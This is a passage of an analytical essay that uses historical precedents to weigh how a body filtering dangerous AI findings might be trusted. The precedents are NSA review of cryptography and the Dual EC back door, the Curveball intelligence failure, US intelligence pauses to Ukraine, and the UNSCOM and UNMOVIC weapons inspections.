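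By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised national security concerns about two, which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, still judged the scheme a failure that its intended participants had "all but officially ignored". Forty-six is not a trivial number for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. But a few cooperative institutions may account for much of the total, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography papers.

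Two objections in 46 papers suggest that the NSA was restrained, although authors who expected trouble had good reason not to submit. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get past the review. George Davida, a member of the study group, dissented from the plan because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. A few years earlier, the government had briefly placed a secrecy order on his encryption device. General compulsory review never came, and the voluntary scheme faded as the field outgrew the few dozen researchers it had been designed for.

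### The back door in Dual EC

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. A generator such as Dual EC expands a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers, and an attacker who can predict the stream can work out the keys.

Dual EC has two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number, *s*, and repeats two steps:

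1. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of one coordinate of the result as its random output.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s* and takes one coordinate of the result as the next secret number.

The danger is that someone may know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From the output, this person can reconstruct the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the attacker the generator's next secret number, and with it the rest of the stream. Suppose *d* is 5 and *s* is 7. The output reveals 7*Q*, which the attacker multiplies by 5 to get 35*Q*. Since *P* is 5*Q*, this equals 7*P*, which contains the next secret number. The attacker can do this without knowing *s*. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but the attacker only has to try up to 65,536 possibilities to recover them.

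Whoever creates the constants can choose *d* first and calculate one point from the other. Anyone else would have to solve the hard problem to find *d*. Mathematical analysis can therefore show that a back door is possible, but not whether anyone has the key. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe in *Dual EC* how they and other researchers put constants with a known *d* into commercial software. A cluster of 16 processors then took less than three seconds to break an encrypted web connection made by one product.

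### From private doubts to withdrawal

NIST staff had doubts about Dual EC well before the agency adopted it. In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the information an attacker would need. Johnson also wrote that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating *Q*, and that "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

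Researchers at Certicom had found the possible back door by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to an American standards committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already relied on them. NIST added instructions for generating other points, but advised against using them and certified only products that used the NSA's.

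Academics also showed in 2006 that Dual EC's output was biased. Releasing fewer bits at each step would have fixed this and, as people later realised, closed the back door. Felten reports that the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and that NIST accepted this. NIST published the standard, including Dual EC, in June 2006.

In August 2007 Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, explained the possible back door at a cryptography conference. NIST responded to public criticism by saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator. Most academic cryptographers assumed that Dual EC would be abandoned, but more than fifty certified software modules eventually included it. RSA Security made it the default in a widely sold software library, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a deal to do so.

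On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, agency memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. In April 2014 it proposed removing the generator, and in June 2015 it issued a final standard without it.

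Nobody has published *d*, so the proof is incomplete, but Felten considers it "highly likely" that the NSA created a back door. Richard George, a former technical director on the agency's defensive side, says the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was content for others to pick their own constants. This innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with the certification rule or the reported payment to RSA.

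According to Woit (2015), in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, George also wrote that he had never heard of a proven weakness linked to the NSA, "just innuendo". He supported this by describing an older case in which critics had accused the agency of weakening a standard that it had strengthened. The description fits DES, but the NSA's good conduct in the 1970s is weak evidence about constants that a later generation of its staff chose in secret.

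Dual EC also endangered people whom the NSA had no wish to spy on. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own constant, *Q*. Outside researchers found that someone had replaced *Q* in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new constant decrypt customers' private network traffic. The change went unnoticed for three years. The intruder did not need the NSA's secret number, because the product already contained a generator whose constants could hide such a number.

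### NIST's outside review

After the Snowden reports, NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers, to examine how it made encryption standards. The committee recruited seven experts from universities, companies and standards bodies, including one from Belgium. NIST answered their questions frankly, but nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting, and the review did not cover the NSA's procedures. The NSA also vetted its correspondence with NIST before the experts could see it, so a party to the dispute controlled part of the evidence.

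Felten, one of the seven, concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA". NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. A NIST employee told the experts that the institute had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one. The second question is more useful to outsiders because they can answer it without knowing anyone's intentions. Felten thought NIST could have removed the doubt by generating new constants at random in a public ceremony.

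In July 2014 the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and make itself able to reject the NSA's advice. Under a 1989 memorandum, a working group with three members each from NIST and the NSA had reviewed security techniques before publication. If the agencies disagreed, either could take the dispute to cabinet level and possibly to the president, and no action could be taken in the meantime. The NSA denied that this gave it a veto. Felten thought that any effective veto would have been inappropriate, and noted that the wording had changed by 2010.

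The review left one suspicion unresolved. The NSA had also supplied the starting values, or seeds, for elliptic curves that NIST recommends, including P-256, the main subject of some of the 2026 rumours. NIST confirmed that the seeds produce the curves through a one-way function, so the NSA could not have picked a curve directly. But it could have tried many seeds. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the agency, it would have needed about a million attempts on average to find one. Felten saw no evidence that the NSA had done this but could not rule it out. NIST told the experts that public research had found no class of weak curves large enough to make such a search practical. Much like the critics of DES in the 1980s, a government that relied on P-256 in 2014 therefore could not be sure that the NSA had not hidden a weakness in it.

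### How long the truth took

Researchers outside the NSA cleared the DES tables of suspicion about 13 years after NIST adopted them, when they independently rediscovered the attack the tables were designed to resist. Coppersmith published his explanation of the design four years later. Researchers using public mathematics found the possible back door in Dual EC only 14 months after NIST published the standard. Evidence that the NSA had planted it came from a leak more than seven years after publication.

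Official oversight did less to settle either question. The Senate's finding on DES could not persuade people who had no access to the evidence, and NIST commissioned its outside review only after the Snowden reports.

NIST also published both standards in full, so outsiders like Biham and Shamir could test the tables, and Shumow and Ferguson could study the generator. A government that receives a four-page summary of an AI finding has nothing comparable to examine. It might rediscover the finding on its own, but academic cryptographers took about 16 years to publish what IBM had known in 1974. AI could shorten such delays, mainly for states with access to models as capable as the filtering body's.

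### Attack and defence in one agency

In its ordinary work, the NSA already faces the conflict of interest it would have as a filter for AI findings. If an analyst finds a flaw in a cipher that protects both American banks and a foreign ministry, the agency has to choose between reporting the flaw and exploiting it, and outsiders may never learn that it faced this choice. Documents leaked by Snowden also described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems".

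This conflict makes the agency's assurances hard to interpret. When Abernathy asked whether it had ever tried to weaken any code, the NSA replied that weakening codes for the US government would defeat its mission. It did not say whether it had tried to weaken codes used by banks or foreign governments.

The case for combining the two roles is that people who break codes know best how to protect them. DES resisted differential cryptanalysis because its designers already understood the attack. The NSA later suggested a correction to a widely used standard for verifying data. Landau argues that Google was right to ask the agency for help after intruders broke into Gmail accounts, because no other part of the government had the expertise. In the 1970s the NSA warned IBM that Soviet agents were listening to its executives' calls. Landau finds that from the mid-1990s the NSA's defensive side quietly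 helped secure private communications, even though this could make American wiretapping harder.

The NSA does not always favour secrecy. Landau (1988) describes how three Israeli researchers received an American secrecy order on work they had already presented at conferences. The agency apparently helped get the order lifted, though nobody would confirm it.

Moving the defenders into a separate organisation would remove much of the conflict, but they would then depend on the code-breakers to tell them about new attacks. The 2014 review favoured keeping the NSA's advice while ensuring that others could check it. Its model was NIST's open competition to replace DES, in which cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates in public. Public review works for a cipher, which everyone is meant to see, but a filtering body cannot use it for a dangerous AI finding. The body therefore has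 more reason than NIST to keep the release decision away from anyone who could use the finding as a weapon.

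## Intelligence sharing and the Iraq informant Curveball

Governments already share dangerous secrets under rules that let the agency that supplied a secret decide whether to release it. These rules protect informants, but they also let an agency share a claim while withholding its doubts about it. In the early 2000s, American agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, whom Germany would not let them question. His invented account of mobile germ-weapon factories reached the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

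### Who decides what to pass on

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for originator control in American intelligence agencies. Under its *ICD 710*, originators choose how secret their information is and how widely it may be shared. They are supposed to choose the lowest secrecy level and the loosest limits that are appropriate, but they decide for themselves what is appropriate. If they mark a report ORCON, short for "originator controlled", a recipient needs their permission before passing it on.

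The third-party rule applies the same principle between countries. If Norway tells the United States about a Russian submarine, the United States may not tell Japan without asking Norway first, even if the submarine is heading for Japan. Some agencies also count their own parliament's oversight committee as a third party.

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence more freely than this. Their arrangement, known as the Five Eyes, grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on intercepted communications. Members routinely exchange such material unless one has a reason to withhold an item. Germany and France are American allies but not members. The NSA's private briefing of Britain in 2026 is consistent with this pattern of sharing.

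A tear line lets an agency share part of a secret report. The writer puts a summary below a line at the bottom, and recipients without clearance for the full text get only the summary. Suppose an agency reports in the full text that a port clerk it pays saw a shipment of nerve-gas ingredients leave on a named ship on 3 May. Below the line, it writes only that a ship carrying such ingredients probably left the port in early May. A foreign customs service can act on the warning, but it can't tell whether the warning is based on a photograph, an intercepted call or the word of one paid clerk.

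The American rules are in ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. A tear line must be consistent with the facts and judgements in the full report, and most ORCON reports about threats must have one. If another American agency asks for a tear line, the originator generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours in an emergency, and must give reasons for a refusal. The requesting agency can appeal to the head of the agency that refused, and the Director of National Intelligence can settle any remaining disputes.

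These rights belong to American agencies, and the directive gives foreign governments no appeal. Originators may also leave out information from sensitive foreign partners, anything that identifies a source, and anything else an agency head exempts with the Director's agreement.

### A hundred reports from one informant

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, began passing on his claims in early 2000. He said Iraq had several mobile factories for germ weapons, that one had started production as early as 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. By September 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost a hundred reports based on what he told the Germans.

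The BND would not let American officers question Curveball. It said that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. One American met him in May 2000 to check him for signs of exposure to a biological agent or of vaccination against one. The results were inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover.

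Detail was lost at almost every stage between Curveball and the Security Council. Analysts in Washington read summaries of his answers that BND officers had written in German and American staff had translated. In January 2003, three years after the first reports, the CIA was still asking for transcripts of the questions and answers. Unlike most summaries, a transcript can show whether an interviewer suggested an answer.

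Officers at the Defense Intelligence Agency saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe Curveball. The analysts could check whether the factories he described were technically possible, and American contractors confirmed that the design would work. But this could not establish whether he had ever seen one. That required checking his employment, travel and motives, which no American agency managed to do before the war.

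American intelligence assessments also became less cautious. In December 2000 analysts wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. In that October's National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American agencies, analysts expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

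Most of the evidence for the mobile factories still came from Curveball, although the estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources. Analysts thought three other informants supported him, each with a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but it had not recalled his report, and analysts began using it again that summer. Another took back his story in October 2003.

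Four independent informants provide much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that mobile factories exist, and each informant is four times as likely to describe them when they exist as when they don't. One informant raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Four independent informants raise them to 256 to 1, or more than 99%. A hundred reports from the same informant leave the odds close to 4 to 1, because if he lied in the first, he probably lied in the rest.

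The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but a senator would have thought it meant he was trustworthy.

### Refused requests and missing doubts

Intelligence services raised doubts about Curveball well before the war. Early in 2001 the BND told the Americans that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The same year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile factories supposedly used. American analysts dismissed this, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another service that received his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator. Both that service and the BND continued to back him officially.

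In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief asked a BND representative over lunch whether the Americans could talk to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative called Curveball "crazy", said a meeting would be a waste of time, and worried that he was making things up. The representative also warned that the BND would deny all this if pressed, to avoid embarrassment.

The CIA asked again for access on 18 December. Two days later the BND refused, but agreed that the United States could use the information in public if it protected the source. The BND was still refusing access in late January. CIA officers wrote to headquarters at the time that the BND could not vouch for the information, and that exposing Curveball would lead to the deaths of the family he had left in Iraq.

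Doubts about Curveball became milder as they passed up through the CIA. At a heated meeting on 19 December, an officer from the division that dealt with the Germans argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball, while the analyst in charge of assessing Iraqi biological weapons defended him. An aide to the deputy director then wrote in a summary that the American agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review". Further down, the aide mentioned that the BND might be lowering its opinion of him.

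Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the claim about mobile factories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned problems to Tenet by telephone the night before. McLaughlin does not remember any such warning, and Tenet denies that the subject came up. Nobody seems to have told Powell, who had spent several days trying to remove doubtful claims from the speech. The other Council members had even less information. They saw drawings of the factories and heard that the evidence came from eyewitnesses. Germany had a seat on the Council that month, but its private doubts about Curveball did not come up in the debate.

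CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. The agency withdrew his reports in May, more than a year after the invasion, and suspected that he had lied to win permanent asylum. The following year, a presidential commission called the reliance on Curveball, and the failure to scrutinise him, the "primary reason" that the agencies had misjudged Iraq's biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

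German control over access explains only part of this failure. American analysts already had the satellite images and the warnings from foreign services, but they explained them away because they were convinced that Iraq was hiding weapons. Direct access would probably still have helped. The interviewers in 2004 could draw on what investigators in Iraq had learned from Curveball's relatives and former supervisors, but the wall was visible in images from 2001, so anyone allowed to question him could have asked about it before the war.

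### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From November 2021 American officials warned allies that Russia might be preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They published an unusual amount of their intelligence, including a claim that Russia planned to stage a fake attack as a pretext. British officials agreed. French and German officials accepted that Russian forces were gathering but doubted that Vladimir Putin would order an invasion on that scale. When the invasion began on 24 February 2022, the head of Germany's BND was in Kyiv and had to leave by road.

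The memory of Iraq was one reason for the doubts. Besides trusting Curveball, American agencies had taken months to recognise that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forged. Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, acknowledged this history at the Security Council on 17 February 2022 and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. The French also had their own analysis. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde soon after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The cost did turn out to be enormous, while many of the American officials who correctly predicted the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall within days, which it did not.

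The allies could check part of the American warning. Companies such as Maxar sold satellite images in which anyone could count tanks, tents and field hospitals near the border, and Russians posted videos of military trains. When Russia announced in mid-February that some units were going home, outsiders could look for signs of a withdrawal. But the images and videos could not show whether commanders had orders to attack. The allies had to trust secret sources for that, which the United States would describe but not fully reveal.

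Governments judging the American warning of a Russian attack in 2022 had a better test than the Security Council had in 2003. Inspectors had searched Iraq for mobile factories for years without finding any, and the CIA took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well, so no search could have counted against the claim. In 2022 a Russian withdrawal would have counted heavily against the warning, although the warning would have looked just as wrong if it had deterred the attack. The encryption warnings of 2026 were harder to test, because foreign governments could watch American companies replace their encryption but could not examine the flaw.

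### Cutting off Ukraine

Three years after Russia's 2022 invasion, the United States withheld intelligence from Ukraine to put pressure on it. Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued on television in the Oval Office in late February 2025. The United States then suspended military aid and, on 5 March, intelligence sharing. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the pause and explained that Trump had questioned whether Zelenskyy was committed to peace, according to *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine* (Bruton, 2025). A Ukrainian official told Sky News that the pause covered all intelligence, not just information for attacks inside Russia.

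The pause also covered the commercial satellite images that had served as an independent check in 2022. Ukraine received Maxar's images through an American government portal, and Seyler (2025) reported for ABC News that the agency in charge had suspended Ukrainian access. According to Arab News, Maxar said its other customer programmes had not changed, so Ukraine might still have been able to buy images another way. But Ukraine had relied on the same government for both the images and the secret intelligence, and it lost both within days.

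The pause lasted about a week. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume military aid and intelligence sharing (Michigan Public, 2025). The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, confirmed the next day that the pause was over, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. Because the United States had also stopped sending weapons, it is hard to say how much the loss of intelligence contributed to Ukraine's decision.

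Just Security's *What Just Happened* interprets the pause as part of a broader effort to push Zelenskyy towards a peace deal, and notes that such pauses have happened before. In the 1980s the United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand, a Five Eyes member, after New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports.

In October 2026 Ukraine could not be sure whether the United States had again stopped sharing intelligence with it. Five Russian ballistic missiles hit Kyiv on the night of 12 to 13 October without early warning from Ukraine's partners, according to *Zelenskyy says Ukraine received no intelligence from partners about missiles* (Arhirova and Spike, 2026). More missiles struck without warning the next evening. The United States can spot a launch immediately and had alerted Ukraine in the past. Some of these missiles arrive within a few minutes,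 so even a short delay can make a warning useless. Trump said the United States was still sharing intelligence. A senior Ukrainian official said the explanation Kyiv received described the lapse as a "failure" and suggested a cause such as the weather.

The United States also had a possible motive, since Trump blamed Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries for record diesel prices at home. On 13 October, Zelenskyy said that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless the strikes ended, but had not yet done so (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing*, 2026). He also said that day that Ukraine had not hit any Russian energy sites since Trump announced an energy ceasefire two days earlier. The threat may therefore have had some effect even if Washington never carried it out.

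Other Ukrainian officials said more directly on 14 October that the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some kinds of intelligence (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*). CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* (2026) cites sources who said the administration may have held back warnings of strikes that killed six people and cut power to 600,000. The warnings had resumed by 18 October. Reuters' *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelensky says* (2026) reports Zelenskyy's statement that someone had interrupted the intelligence and later "de-blocked" it.

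"De-blocked" suggests a deliberate decision, but the published evidence doesn't establish one. Ukraine could not easily tell a technical fault from a punishment, and the United States did not have to admit to either. Ukraine did know that warnings were missing, because missiles landed without them. If the host country of the joint AI laboratory did not send some reports to a member that had voted against it, that member might not notice, because it would not know how many reports to expect.

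Using intelligence as leverage also hurts the supplier, because recipients start looking for alternatives. The Belfer Center (2025) interviewed the intelligence historian Calder Walton about what the 2025 pause signalled to European allies and whether other countries could fill the gap if the United States stepped back again.

### The case for originator control

The main defence of originator control is that agencies would otherwise keep much of this intelligence to themselves. Germany repeatedly refused to give the United States, its most powerful ally, access to Curveball. If the rules had required Germany to hand over the informant or his name, it might well have shared nothing. That would have been better in this case because Curveball was lying, but many informants tell the truth, and some have families whom the government they are informing on could harm.

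The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each of thirty governments independently has a 2% chance of leaking an informant's name in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Few agencies would accept that risk, and few informants would agree to talk if they faced it.

This argument justifies withholding an informant's identity better than it justifies withholding the supplier's doubts. The BND could have stated officially, without revealing who the informant was, that it had only one, that it had never confirmed his story, and that he might be a fabricator. The 2012 American directive now requires some of this disclosure, since agencies must tell the recipients of a tear line when they change their opinion of a source's credibility. But they may still leave out operational details connected with a source, and an agency embarrassed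 by its informant's drinking could use that exception to avoid mentioning it.

A filtering body has less reason than a spy agency to keep sources secret, because AI findings rarely have an informant to protect and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. But a tear line works because the most sensitive part of a spy report, the source, is usually separate from the useful part, the warning. In the laboratory's virus method, the same instructions are both sensitive and useful. If the review office removes everything that could help a weapons programme, it also removes what a scientist in an excluded state would need to check its claims.

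## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Syria

A government that won't show its intelligence to thirty other governments may still show it to one international organisation that can keep it secret. Weapons inspectorates have relied on this arrangement since the early 1990s, and they are the closest precedent for a filtering body that serves many states. One inspectorate showed that documents American agencies had held for months were forged. Another never resumed inspections after reports that the United States had used it to spy.

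### The bank vault

The research most favourable to filtering bodies comes from the political scientists Carnegie and Carson. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) considers a government that has secretly learned that another is breaking an international rule. Publishing the evidence would help punish the violator, but it would also show how the government found out. When Germany released surveillance photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, for instance, Bosnian Serbs destroyed the graves, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the pair's later book. Governments therefore often stay silent, as the United States did in 1978 when it had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme.

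In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson explain why two obvious compromises tend to fail. A government can release only its conclusion, as with a tear line, but then others must take an interested party's word without evidence. Or it can show everything to a few close allies, but there are usually too few of them to matter. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a hidden nuclear site, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

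The IAEA offers a third route. American officials show the raw intelligence to a few of its experts, who compare it with other sources and perhaps inspect the site. The agency then gives its conclusion to Ghana and Estonia, along with anything its own inspectors found. Carnegie and Carson liken such an organisation to a bank vault. It must be able to keep secrets, and its members must believe its staff are competent and reasonably neutral. It doesn't have to be perfectly secure. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few governments known for hacking to get into some of its systems, but used the systems anyway because most governments couldn't get in.

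To test the idea, Carnegie and Carson compared organisations before and after they gained or lost the ability to protect secrets. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked what its members declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, it began accepting intelligence from members about one another, and it later improved its protection of that intelligence. Carnegie and Carson used new data on these disclosures and all known proliferation cases, and found that stronger protection led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In one case, American intelligence allowed the agency to insist on visiting additional sites in Iran. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also judged that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

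The finding about sharing is easier to accept than the finding about facilities. Carnegie and Carson credit the end of the Cold War with making the IAEA's reforms possible, and the same change could have led some governments to abandon nuclear projects for reasons unrelated to the reforms. Neither finding measures whether the vault's conclusions were accurate, which is what an excluded state most needs to know. An agency that received twice as much intelligence and slanted every conclusion would look as successful on sharing as an accurate agency that received the same amount.

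Governments that supply intelligence also choose what to share. If France gives a war crimes tribunal evidence against one Serbian leader, nobody outside France knows what it has kept back about the others. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report their rivals and protect their friends. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and *Briefly Noted* says this has drawn more scrutiny to Iran and less to American allies such as Pakistan. The comparison is a little unfair, since Pakistan never joined the treaty that would give the agency broad rights to inspect it. Still, even inspectors who scrupulously follow every lead can end up serving the governments that choose which leads to give them.

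Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* gives another reason why even well-meaning governments hide violations. If everyone learns how many states are cheating on a nuclear agreement, the honest ones may feel threatened and start to doubt it, so its enforcers publicise violations selectively. A filtering body with good intentions could conceal AI findings for the same reason.

The vault argument applies best to AI findings that belong to a government or a company, because the owner can withhold them. It is weaker for the joint laboratory with the virus method, because the review office there doesn't have to persuade anyone to share.

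### Spying through UNSCOM

The UN's first inspectorate in Iraq relied on member governments for staff and equipment as well as tips. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM started without an approved budget. A former member recalled in a United Nations oral history that governments lent it experts and paid their salaries, while the UN paid only support staff such as secretaries and travel clerks. Germany provided helicopter support, and the United States supplied photographs from reconnaissance flights.

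On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe, citing sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's investigation of how Iraq hid its weapons to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. They wrote that this intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes the month before. Annan's spokesman said the same day that "we have only rumours" and that Annan's staff, unlike UNSCOM, had no access to classified American intelligence, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied the story. "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" he told reporters, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

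The Clinton administration then confirmed part of it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It acknowledged that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages, and said that UNSCOM had asked for this. American officials gave Butler and his American deputy the intercepts that concerned banned weapons and kept other material. They said Iraq was to blame for the overlap because the same services guarded both the weapons and the regime.

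The overlap was a real difficulty, because officers moving missile parts and officers arranging the president's movements might well have used the same radio network and the same code. Even so, UNSCOM had lent its name to an operation whose raw findings it did not receive. The United States decided which intercepts the inspectors would see, so UNSCOM was itself an excluded party for this purpose.

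A second report, in the Washington Post on 2 March 1999, said that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the operation that the administration had confirmed, this one was unknown to UNSCOM and intercepted messages that had nothing to do with its mandate. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, said they had known nothing about it.

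The story of the antennas comes from unnamed American officials, so it is less certain than the radio interception. If it is correct, the denials may have been sincere, because the technicians would have deceived UNSCOM's chairman as well as the Iraqis. An honest director's word gives an excluded state little assurance if the director doesn't control the equipment.

Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM's inspectors were collecting intelligence for hostile purposes, and had for a time barred Americans from the teams. Iraq was not an impartial source, since it had admitted in the mid-1990s to running a programme of concealment and deception. But UNSCOM's successor later acknowledged a "strong perception" that the United States, and perhaps to a lesser degree Britain, had compromised UNSCOM's independence.

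Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the air strikes. The scandal did not cause this break, but the reports gave UNSCOM's opponents on the Security Council a strong argument against sending the same organisation back, and Russia called for its abolition. No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq again, apart from routine nuclear checks, until November 2002. In the meantime Iraq resumed work on banned missiles.

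### Staff, pay and intelligence under UNMOVIC

A panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed what had gone wrong. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so the inspectors were largely reviewing themselves, but they still recommended substantial changes. In its March 1999 report to the UN Security Council, the panel called for inspectors with "a clear United Nations identity" and for a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix came to lead.

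The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC made most of its staff UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. A government could lend an unpaid expert only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, a small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work, so Blix did not have to ask governments for donations. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, which gave foreign technicians fewer chances to hide things in it.

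UNMOVIC could receive intelligence only through its chairman and a single office. The official in charge assessed each item and shared sensitive ones only with the chairman and people the chairman named. Governments could send information to UNMOVIC but would get none back. The plan allowed staff to ask for clarification and to tell governments what interested them, so a little information could still get out. For example, if an inspector asks the CIA for satellite images of a particular fertiliser plant, the CIA learns which plant the inspectors suspect.

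These protections had drawbacks. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concedes that governments normally expect something in return for intelligence, and that the one-way rule may have discouraged some from sharing. The inspectors could not say how much they had missed. Independent hiring also had a drawback, because many countries had lent UNSCOM their very best people in its early years. Few people have produced germ weapons in bulk, and they come from a handful of states. UNMOVIC trained a reserve of inspectors from more than fifty countries and still struggled to fill some specialities. A filtering body for AI would face a similar shortage, since many of the people able to judge a new attack on elliptic curves work for the companies whose models find such attacks.

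The new rules did not fully remove national loyalties. UNSCOM's commissioners, who advised its chairman, had mostly echoed their countries' views, and some members of UNMOVIC's advisory college also voiced national concerns, though the members of both groups had been chosen as individuals.

UNMOVIC had less than four months of inspections to show its independence. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile factories Curveball had described, although the United States, UNMOVIC's most powerful backer, had said they existed. An inspectorate staffed and paid by the United States might have found this harder to report.

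### The Niger documents

At the same meeting, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were fake. Uranium can fuel a nuclear weapon once enriched, so the alleged sale had become an important part of the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The agency had waited far longer for the documents than it took to discredit them. It first asked for them in September 2002, after Britain published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. On 19 December the US State Department publicly named Niger as the source of the uranium. *The Chronology of Key Intelligence Issues*, from the Australian Parliament, records that the agency asked the United States for information immediately afterwards. Both accounts could be right if the December request repeated the earlier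 one in more specific terms.

American officials briefed the agency on 4 and 5 February 2003 and handed over the documents that month, warning that they could not confirm the reports of a deal. By 3 March the agency had given the United States its analysis, according to a government memo released by the US Department of Justice. The agency had waited more than four months for the documents and analysed them in about four weeks at most.

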